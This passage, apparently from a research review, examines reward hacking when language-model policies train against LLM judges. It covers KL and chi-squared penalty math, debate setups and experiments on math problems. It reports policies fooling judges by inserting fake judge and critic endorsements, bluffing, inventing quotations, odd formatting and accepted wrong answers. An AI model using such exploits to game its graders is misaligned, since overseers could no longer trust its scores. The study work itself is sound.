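Estimating σ from a test set is unsafe because the sample can miss rare, large errors. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, except that one answer in a million contains an exploit worth 6 extra points. A test set of 738 answers would almost certainly miss the exploit, giving an estimate of about 0.5. A policy that always used the exploit would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, nats from the starting model. With σ = 0.5, the formula allows a rise of 2.6 points at that divergence, but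 the actual rise is 6. The true sub-Gaussian scale must therefore be at least 1.14, more than twice the measured standard deviation.

### Preference data and the KL budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the same derivation to limit the improvement in true quality, with σ as the spread of quality among the starting model's answers. They add a second limit that comes from the data behind the proxy. If a reward model learned from M comparisons, those comparisons covered at most 2M answers, and only a share p of these are relevant to any given question. The best of 2pM draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the average, and the data contain no information about answers outside that set. The gain therefore can't exceed

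$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The paper also constructs a proxy that reaches this limit up to a constant factor, so the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. It recommends increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget gives up available improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

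To test the dependence on M, they took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preference comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed model to each of 128 new questions and found the highest gold score that any amount of selection could reach. Without noise in the preference labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise flipped a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

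The square root fits well, but the results don't show that it fits better than other forms. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M did about as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it did slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers from a policy whose weights stayed fixed, so they haven't shown that a budget set by log(pM) would protect a reinforcement learning run.

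M has no clear meaning for a prompted judge. The judge learned to grade from its general training text, any feedback its developer used later, and the instructions in its prompt, none of which provides a count of comparisons on the task. M is only slightly clearer for fine-tuned judges. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about 164,000 graded examples, but the Qwen3 models they started from could already grade answers. Someone could search for the KL divergence at which a prompted judge's grades stop being useful, but that search requires a gold standard and would make the formula unnecessary.

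### What the penalty does to an exploit

With a KL penalty of β per nat, the policy that maximizes the training objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for direct preference optimization:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{C},$$

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\ln C$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with π₀ cancel and leave

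$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\ln C-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

The KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength, so it doesn't rule any answer out. If an exploit earns Δ more reward than ordinary answers, its odds relative to them rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For example, an exploit with starting odds of one in a million and a reward advantage of 0.3 ends up with odds of $e^{0.3/\beta}$ in a million.

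| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of outputs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 0.03 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 0.01 | 10 trillion | over 99.9% |

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the exploit's share of outputs from 0.04% to about 77%. The switch happens near β = Δ/ln(1/odds), which is 0.022 here. Raising Δ has the same effect. If the policy found a version of the exploit worth 0.75 instead of 0.3, the share would be about 77% even at β = 0.05. A developer who sees almost no hacking at one setting therefore can't assume that it would stay rare with a slightly weaker penalty or a slightly better exploit.

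The formula has no term for quality, so a correct method that the starting model uses once in a million answers, and that earns 0.3 more than the model's usual attempts, ends at exactly the same share as the exploit. The penalty favors behavior that the starting model already shows. That helps when exploits are rare and good answers are common, but many of the judge errors in Wang's experiments were common from the start.

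Suppose that on a hard question the starting model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a fluent wrong answer that the judge accepts 50% of the time, and a wrong answer that the judge rejects 40% of the time. Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and fluent wrong answers stay five times as common as correct ones at every value of β. With almost no penalty, the judge accepts nearly everything, but accuracy reaches only about 17%. A stronger penalty only brings back some of the rejected answers.

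In practice, training programs estimate the divergence one token at a time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty at each token is about β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, whereas the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. These differences add up over the answer, so a short exploit can incur a smaller penalty than a real improvement. If a phrase that used to appear in one in a thousand answers now appears in all of them, it adds 6.9 nats, while a better way of reasoning that makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely than before adds 9.9 nats.

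### Heavy tails and the chi-squared alternative

The limit of σ√(2K) assumes that errors have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, where huge errors are still rare but more likely than with light tails. The average reward can then rise without bound at a negligible KL divergence, while the true quality barely changes.

For example, suppose the chance that the judge's error exceeds z is 1/z³. A policy answers as the starting model does 99.9% of the time, and in the remaining 0.1% it gives only answers with errors above one million. The starting model gives such answers with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so always giving them would produce a KL divergence of 41 nats, but giving them 0.1% of the time produces less than 0.05 nats. The average reward rises by about 1,500 points. The KL penalty on this policy would be very small, and 99.9% of its answers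 would be no better than before.

LLM judges mostly give bounded grades, so the average reward can't grow without limit as it can in the heavy-tailed case. If both the grade and the gold standard run from 0 to 9, the error lies between −9 and 9. Any quantity confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most half the interval's width, here 9 points. But the resulting bound is too loose to rule out ordinary hacking, since at half a nat of KL divergence it allows an average error of 9 points, the whole length of the scale. The one-in-a-million exploit from the table also had a bounded reward. With bounded grades, the policy has to use an exploit often to gain much. This requires more KL divergence than in the heavy-tailed case, but training may well move the policy that far.

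*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. For single answers, chi-squared divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2$ over the starting model's answers. It grows with the square of the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence grows with the logarithm, so it increases much more when training makes very rare answers common. Raising an exploit from one in a million outputs to half of them adds about 6.2 nats of KL divergence but 250,000 of chi-squared divergence.

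The corresponding limit on the judge's error is also simpler. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The only condition on the error's tails is that its variance is finite.

At the optimum of the new objective, an answer's probability rises in proportion to its reward advantage instead of exponentially. If the exploit with an advantage of 0.3 starts at one in a million and β = 0.02, its probability rises by a factor of $1+0.3/(2\times0.02)=8.5$. It then appears in fewer than one output in 100,000, compared with 77% under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty gives much less protection against common errors, because a habit that already appears in one answer in ten can become universal with a chi-squared divergence of only 9. The penalty also suppresses a rare but correct method as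 much as a rare exploit.

### Tests of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

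Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an LLM judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest direct-grading judge with KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and once with no penalty. All the policies showed similar reward hacking when the gold-standard judge graded them.

One possible reason is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty for each nat of KL divergence is equivalent to roughly β times that standard deviation in grade points. At β = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, an exploit that starts in one in a million answers would have to raise the grade by about 1.4 points to offset the penalty for using it in every answer. When the grades in a group are similar, with a standard deviation of 0.05, an increase of only 0.07 points would be enough. The penalty would then be weakest where the judge gives answers similar grades,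 which is also where small biases matter most. Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs.

A third negative result comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics that a judge checked criterion by criterion. The policy's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Raising the KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. The formula for the optimum predicts this if the behavior that earns points is already common before training. The trained policy earned easy points by adding material nobody had asked for, which chatbots already tend to do, so a penalty weak enough to allow learning also allows the padding.

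The clearest results in favor of the penalty come from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. For comparison, they also trained with an exact answer check as the reward, and ran a separate experiment on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) with a learned reward model.

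| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
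| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The GSM8K rows give accuracy on test questions, and the AlpacaFarm rows give the share of comparisons the policy won against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The last column gives results for Ackermann and colleagues' proposed method, which penalizes large gradients instead of distance from the starting model.

The jump from 1.9% to 55.5% is consistent with the idea that a penalty works like early stopping, because the 1.9% was measured after the policy had collapsed. In the smaller model's run, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so a developer with an answer key could have stopped at the peak. The penalty's 3.5-point advantage for that model is also about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The AlpacaFarm results are better evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping, because those runs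 also used early stopping and the penalty still added 6 to 9 points.

Two differences could explain why the penalty helped here and not in the other experiments. Surplus brackets and invented tags must have been rare in the starting model's answers, while the larger model already solved more than a third of the problems. This is the favorable case in the formula, where the exploit is rare and honest answers are common. Ackermann and colleagues also used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each nat of divergence subtracted the same number of grade points throughout the run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* standardized rewards within each group, as Liu and colleagues did. The experiments also differ in their tasks, judges and lengths, so both explanations remain guesses until someone varies one factor at a time.

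In the exact-check rows, where the reward is sound, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% because the departures from the reference model that it discouraged were mostly improvements. Some developers have dropped the penalty for rewards of this kind. With an LLM judge, a developer has to weigh the lost accuracy against the reward hacking the penalty might prevent.

Distance from the starting model may also be the wrong quantity to penalize. In a summarization experiment with a gold-standard reward model, Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference, so the penalty applied only to movement since the last reset. By the formula for the optimum, i resets with penalty β should lead to the same policy as one long run with penalty β/i, since each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. However, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with resets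 won 78.1% of comparisons, while one trained with a fixed reference won 62.2%, and no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. Two policies at a similar distance from the starting model can therefore differ in quality, depending on how they were trained.

The researchers argue that hacked rewards tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer loses the reward. Resets and gradient regularization both steer training toward flatter regions. This explanation fits exploits that rely on odd formatting. The researchers acknowledge that the method could favor a flat region where the proxy is wrong. A judge that accepts many kinds of fluent but wrong solutions might have such regions.

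Each of these methods has a strength that someone must choose. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength for each method and model size. A developer who has only the judge's grades can't run that search properly, because the weakest penalty will usually earn the highest grades.

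## Training runs checked against known answers

On mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can count a judge's errors at every stage of training. Two studies, one by Kenton and colleagues and one by Wang, trained policies on a judge's grades and reserved the answer key for measurement and control runs. In both studies, the policies learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, but their findings differ on what makes this happen sooner or later.

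### A single policy and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They used half the problems for training and half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model graded a stronger one. The judge saw only the question and the policy's written solution, not its private reasoning. The researchers instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that cited advanced results without proving them.

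The researchers ran this setup three times with different random seeds. The judge's grades kept rising on both training and validation problems, while the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In a control run with the answer key as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. So the policy learned some mathematics from the judge's grades, but less than the same model learned from the answer key, and it lost part of the gain with further training.

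Meanwhile, the judge's Matthews correlation with the answer key fell steadily. If p is the policy's accuracy and a is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the coefficient can be written with the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) as

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of these and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.62. If the policy's accuracy stays at 60% but the judge now accepts 58 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.33, while the share of accepted answers rises from 66% to 88%. (These counts are invented.)

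The researchers found that the policy had started to write with more authority, rely on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declare the problem itself flawed. It also inserted comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent, as though they had already checked the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

The policy's prompt may have helped it find this exploit. The prompt described a judge the policy had to convince and an opponent named Bob who would look for errors, so the policy could imitate both characters from the first training step. A policy whose prompt mentions neither might take longer to find the exploit, or might find a different one.

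One such solution, from later in training, answers a problem about a secretary's typing. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the secretary's pile in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 arrives before the afternoon's typing begins, and it answered 128. But letter 9 could also arrive later, or the secretary could have typed it already, and including these cases gives the correct answer, 704. Below its derivation, the policy added remarks in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge calls the logic simple and correct. The real judge accepted the answer, although its own summary put letter 9 last in the typing order and the policy had put it first.

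The judge also checked less as training went on, although its weights and prompt stayed the same. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and they increasingly repeated the policy's steps. A test of this judge on ordinary solutions would have measured the accuracy of the long evaluations, which the policy was no longer getting by the end of training.

Another result helps explain why hacking can outpace learning. The policy did much better on training problems than on validation problems when the answer key supplied the reward, but this gap was much smaller when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, and the gap grew a lot under the answer key but only a little under the judge. They suggest that an exploit works on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few questions on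 which the judge is easy to fool could be enough to teach the policy an exploit it then uses everywhere.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to prevent the hacking with debate. The same model wrote a solution and then, under a different prompt, a critique limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and then cast eight votes. If six went to the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles, but the developers intend to use only the solver afterward.

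| Reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. Debate's accuracy also stayed level after the peak, which matters more than the two extra points because stopping late then loses little accuracy.

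Part of this stability could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none used the lower rate. If the policy moved more slowly, its accuracy might still have fallen in a longer run. But when the researchers tested solvers and critics from different points in training against each other, they found that the solver had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the run. Accuracy held for the rest of the run.

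The critic made a larger difference when the judge was worse. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A single policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the key, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both additions, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critic alone. Letting the solver reply did not help with the normal judge.

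The arguments behind these results were often poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Accuracy can still improve if bluffs work less well against correct solutions than against wrong ones. In one transcript with the normal judge, the critic attacked a correct solution to a problem about geometric sequences, and the judge redid the algebra and rejected the objection.

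Several other changes did no better than the single policy. In one preliminary experiment, the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of grading one, in the hope that errors would be easier to spot next to a correct solution. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper. Debate itself did not help when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic stayed fixed while the solver trained.

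Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that accuracy then collapsed. A solver that loses whether or not it is right learns nothing useful from its reward. The word limits contained the problem, but they also prevented the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. The researchers think the critic in a debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restricts the players. They cite a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

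Instructions didn't keep the critic honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just as it did when prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Training on the judge's grades also taught the solver to ignore a prompt that told it to give wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked near the usual level.

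A further experiment tested the critic's ability to assess solutions separately from its ability to persuade the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when the solver was frozen and the answer key supplied the reward. It learned much more slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it tended to keep its first assessment. Either problem would limit how much even a truthful critic could help.

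Kenton and colleagues propose in their post that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it. The results from all the single-policy setups they tried are consistent with this. Those setups all used Flash Lite, at normal or reduced strength, so they provide little evidence about much better judges.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

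Wang used far smaller models, but varied the judge much more. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K school math problems. Before the judge-graded training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy-judge pairs. Each judge was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and wrote no reasoning. The reward was the judge's probability that the final answer was correct, rescaled, and training used no KL penalty.

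To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers before training. Because the judges started from different FPRs, he compared them by the fooled fraction,

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. A judge that starts at 21.8% reaches h = 0.3 when it accepts 45% of wrong answers. The onset of hacking is the first step at which h stays at or above 0.3 for two consecutive windows of five steps. Wang also used a stricter threshold of 0.5.

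The table sorts the pairs by the judge's AUC on the policy's answers before training. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The late FPR is the average for steps 101 to 150, and the onsets are averages over two to four runs.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | FPR, start → late | Onset (step) | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
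|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 49 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 45 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 17 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 23 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 17 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 23 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 19 | 33% → 11% |
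| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 13 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 14 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 18 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 34 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 17 | 61% → 43% |

No policy's average held-out accuracy rose more than 4 points above its starting level, which is about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems. Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and collapsed under the weakest ones. The judges' acceptance rate for the same held-out answers rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at the start and 91% at step 150, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

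Control runs with the answer key as the reward show how much of the failure was due to the judges' grades. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 9.6, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their grades. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with a range that included zero, so its flat accuracy under the best judge could mean that 150 steps were too few. Its collapses are clearer evidence that the grades were at fault, because its accuracy under the answer key was still 32% at step 150. Each policy had only two control runs.

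The training rollouts looked more favorable than the held-out results. Their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling again, and it went from 51% to 74% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy under the 3-billion-parameter judge. Wang traced most of this rise to a change in sampling. The held-out figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, but in training the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Sampled answers were much less accurate at first. By step 50, this policy's sampled answers to held-out problems had improved by 23 points, while its greedy answers had improved by 3.5 points, a gain within the margin of error. The policy had mainly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favored. The same thing happened when the answer key supplied the reward, so it isn't a sign of hacking. Some of the early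 rise in accuracy that Kenton and colleagues saw could have the same cause.

Rising skill can't easily explain the judges' growing error rates in these runs, because the policies' greedy answers did not get detectably better. Wang also separately examined 324 problems that both policies had failed in every sample before training. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the fooled fraction on these problems late in training was 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger, almost the same as on all problems. So the rise did not come from the policies solving the easy problems and leaving the judge with wrong answers to the hard ones.

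Of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check counted as wrong, 127 set the problem up incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In one of the 220, the policy correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies had not learned to get answers accepted by writing more. In a separate sample of 300 answers that the automatic check had marked as wrong, 5.7% were actually right, mostly in runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Correcting for this lowers the fooled fraction for that judge with the larger policy from 0.41 to 0.37 and changes the other values very little.

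The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 ran Wang's experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the paper under his direction. Wang designed each stage, finalized a written plan before its runs began and read all the sampled answers himself. The paper lists where the work departed from the plans, which makes it easier to tell the planned comparisons from the later ones.

### A few thousand graded answers

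Hacking could begin after only 800 to 3,200 graded answers because Wang's policies did not need to search for an exploit. In the first steps under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy got about 49 of the 64 answers in each step wrong. At its initial false-positive rate, the judge would accept 13 of those wrong answers and about 12 of the 15 correct ones, so about half of the answers it accepted would be wrong from the first batch.

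By onset, this judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, or about 22 per step. Over 17 steps, that adds up to about 300 accepted wrong answers. The same rough calculation gives between 300 and 700 for several other pairs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a similar number for a very different kind of exploit. Its policies learned to send the judge near-empty answers, such as a lone bracket, and exploitation began after the judge had rewarded the pattern 234 to 804 times. But the researchers had planted these patterns in the policy before training. Without planting, a policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 and never exploited the judge.

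In both experiments, a few hundred rewarded mistakes seem to be enough for the mistake to spread, and how long that takes depends on how often the policy already makes mistakes that the judge accepts. Millions of graded answers matter only for exploits that are rare at the start. Kenton and colleagues give their timings as shares of a run without stating its length, so readers can't check whether impersonation spread after a similar number of rewards.

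### Judge accuracy or the gap between judge and policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their most direct evidence is that the policy hacked the weakened judge faster. However, weakening the judge both lowered its accuracy and widened the gap between it and the policy, so the pace of hacking could depend on that gap or on the judge's accuracy alone.

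The explanations have different consequences for developers. If the gap matters, a judge that works well now will fail sooner as the policies it grades improve. If the judge's accuracy matters instead, the same judge should last about as long with a better policy, provided it can still tell that policy's right answers from its wrong ones.

Wang tried to separate the two by comparing pairs in which they point in opposite directions. He measured the judge's lead over the policy as

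$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{\text{acc}}{1-\text{acc}},$$

where acc is the policy's held-out accuracy before training. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The table shows the two comparisons, with the larger lead first in each. All the judges are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Comparison | Policy and judge | Lead | AUC | Onset (step) | Late fooled fraction |
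|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

Hacking started sooner in the first row of each comparison, where the judge had the larger lead, so a larger lead didn't protect the judge. It started 2.6 times sooner in the first comparison and 1.6 times sooner in the second. In both, the judge with the lower AUC failed sooner. The first comparison gives the same result in KL divergence, with onset at 5 to 7 nats for the smaller policy and 13.5 to 16 nats for the larger, so the difference isn't just because one policy moved farther per step. Wang chose both comparisons before running the 3-billion-parameter judge. He added the 0.3 threshold used for these ratios afterward, but at the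 original threshold of 0.5 the ratios are larger, at 3.5 and 1.9.

Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower late fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, uncertainty range −0.94 to −0.14). The late fooled fraction's correlation with the lead was −0.30, with a range that included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Neither AUC nor the lead had a correlation with the onset that could be distinguished from zero.

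These results count against the simplest version of the gap explanation, but the design can't settle the question. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's transformed AUC minus one of two constants, so judges with a high AUC also tend to have a large lead. Wang could not show statistically that AUC predicts either the onset or the late fooled fraction better than the lead does. The 12 pairs also share judges and policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would.

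Some of the results fit neither explanation well. Four of the judges graded both policies, and each had a lower AUC and a smaller lead with the larger policy, so both explanations predict that the larger policy would fool them sooner. At the 0.3 threshold, that happened only with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which the larger policy fooled at step 45 and the smaller one at step 49. The larger policy took 34 steps to fool the Llama judge, while the smaller one took 19. One possible reason is that the larger policy started with more correct answers, which competed with the wrong ones for reward. AUC is also an imprecise guide to how often judges from different families are fooled. With the smaller policy, the Llama and Qwen judges had nearly equal AUCs of 0.842 and 0.844, but the late fooled fraction was 0.67 under the Llama judge and 0.82 under the Qwen judge.

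The most serious limitation is that Wang hardly tested the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge had at least as many parameters as the policy. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Hacking began at about the same step as with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, so the size gap had no apparent effect on when it started. But the smaller judge could solve 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with the policy's 61%, so it wasn't much weaker at the task. It also came from a different model family. In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, the policy overtook the judge and kept improving for a while. Their judge also reasoned at length before voting, whereas Wang's gave its verdict in a single token.

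A better test would train policies of different ability against the same judge, including some clearly better than the judge. It would also need judges with similar AUC on each policy's answers. Otherwise a more skilled policy might fool the judge sooner only because its mistakes are harder to spot, and the two explanations would again predict the same result. Neither study gives direct evidence on whether a much stronger judge would hold up indefinitely.

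### Tasks without an answer key

The mathematics experiments show that rising grades on new questions are not evidence of progress, and that instructions to ignore persuasion don't protect a judge. There is no obvious reason why either finding would be limited to mathematics. The speeds and error rates are less likely to carry over to tasks without an answer key, because they depend on which mistakes the policy already makes and how many of them the judge accepts.

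Judging could be harder on other tasks. A judge that doubts a mathematical solution can redo the calculation, but it can't check an essay or a piece of advice that way. Kenton and colleagues expect it to have more trouble there telling sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible arguments. Their experiment was unusually hard in one respect, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer, so a judge that noticed a flaw had to solve the problem itself. In a research report, a flaw might be enough to justify a lower grade.

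The answer key also doesn't check the reasoning, which people care about too. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, so a judge that rejects it for that reasoning counts as mistaken. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, there may be no clear line between right and wrong, in which case the false positive rate and the fooled fraction have no exact equivalent.

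It is also unclear whether debate would work as well on such tasks. A developer could still notice a critic that wins almost every argument, because the judge's votes show this without an answer key. It would be much harder to tell whether a 100-word limit was preventing the critic from explaining real errors.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Mathematics problems have known answers, so they can be used to test such a stand-in, and it failed in one test on GSM8K. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy on the combined verdict of three judges, which came to accept 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%. A separate Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in the reward also accepted more of the wrong answers, rising from 56% to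 85%. The policy's true accuracy hadn't changed, so a developer who relied on the separate judge would have wrongly concluded that the policy was improving.

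## Training runs checked by a stronger judge

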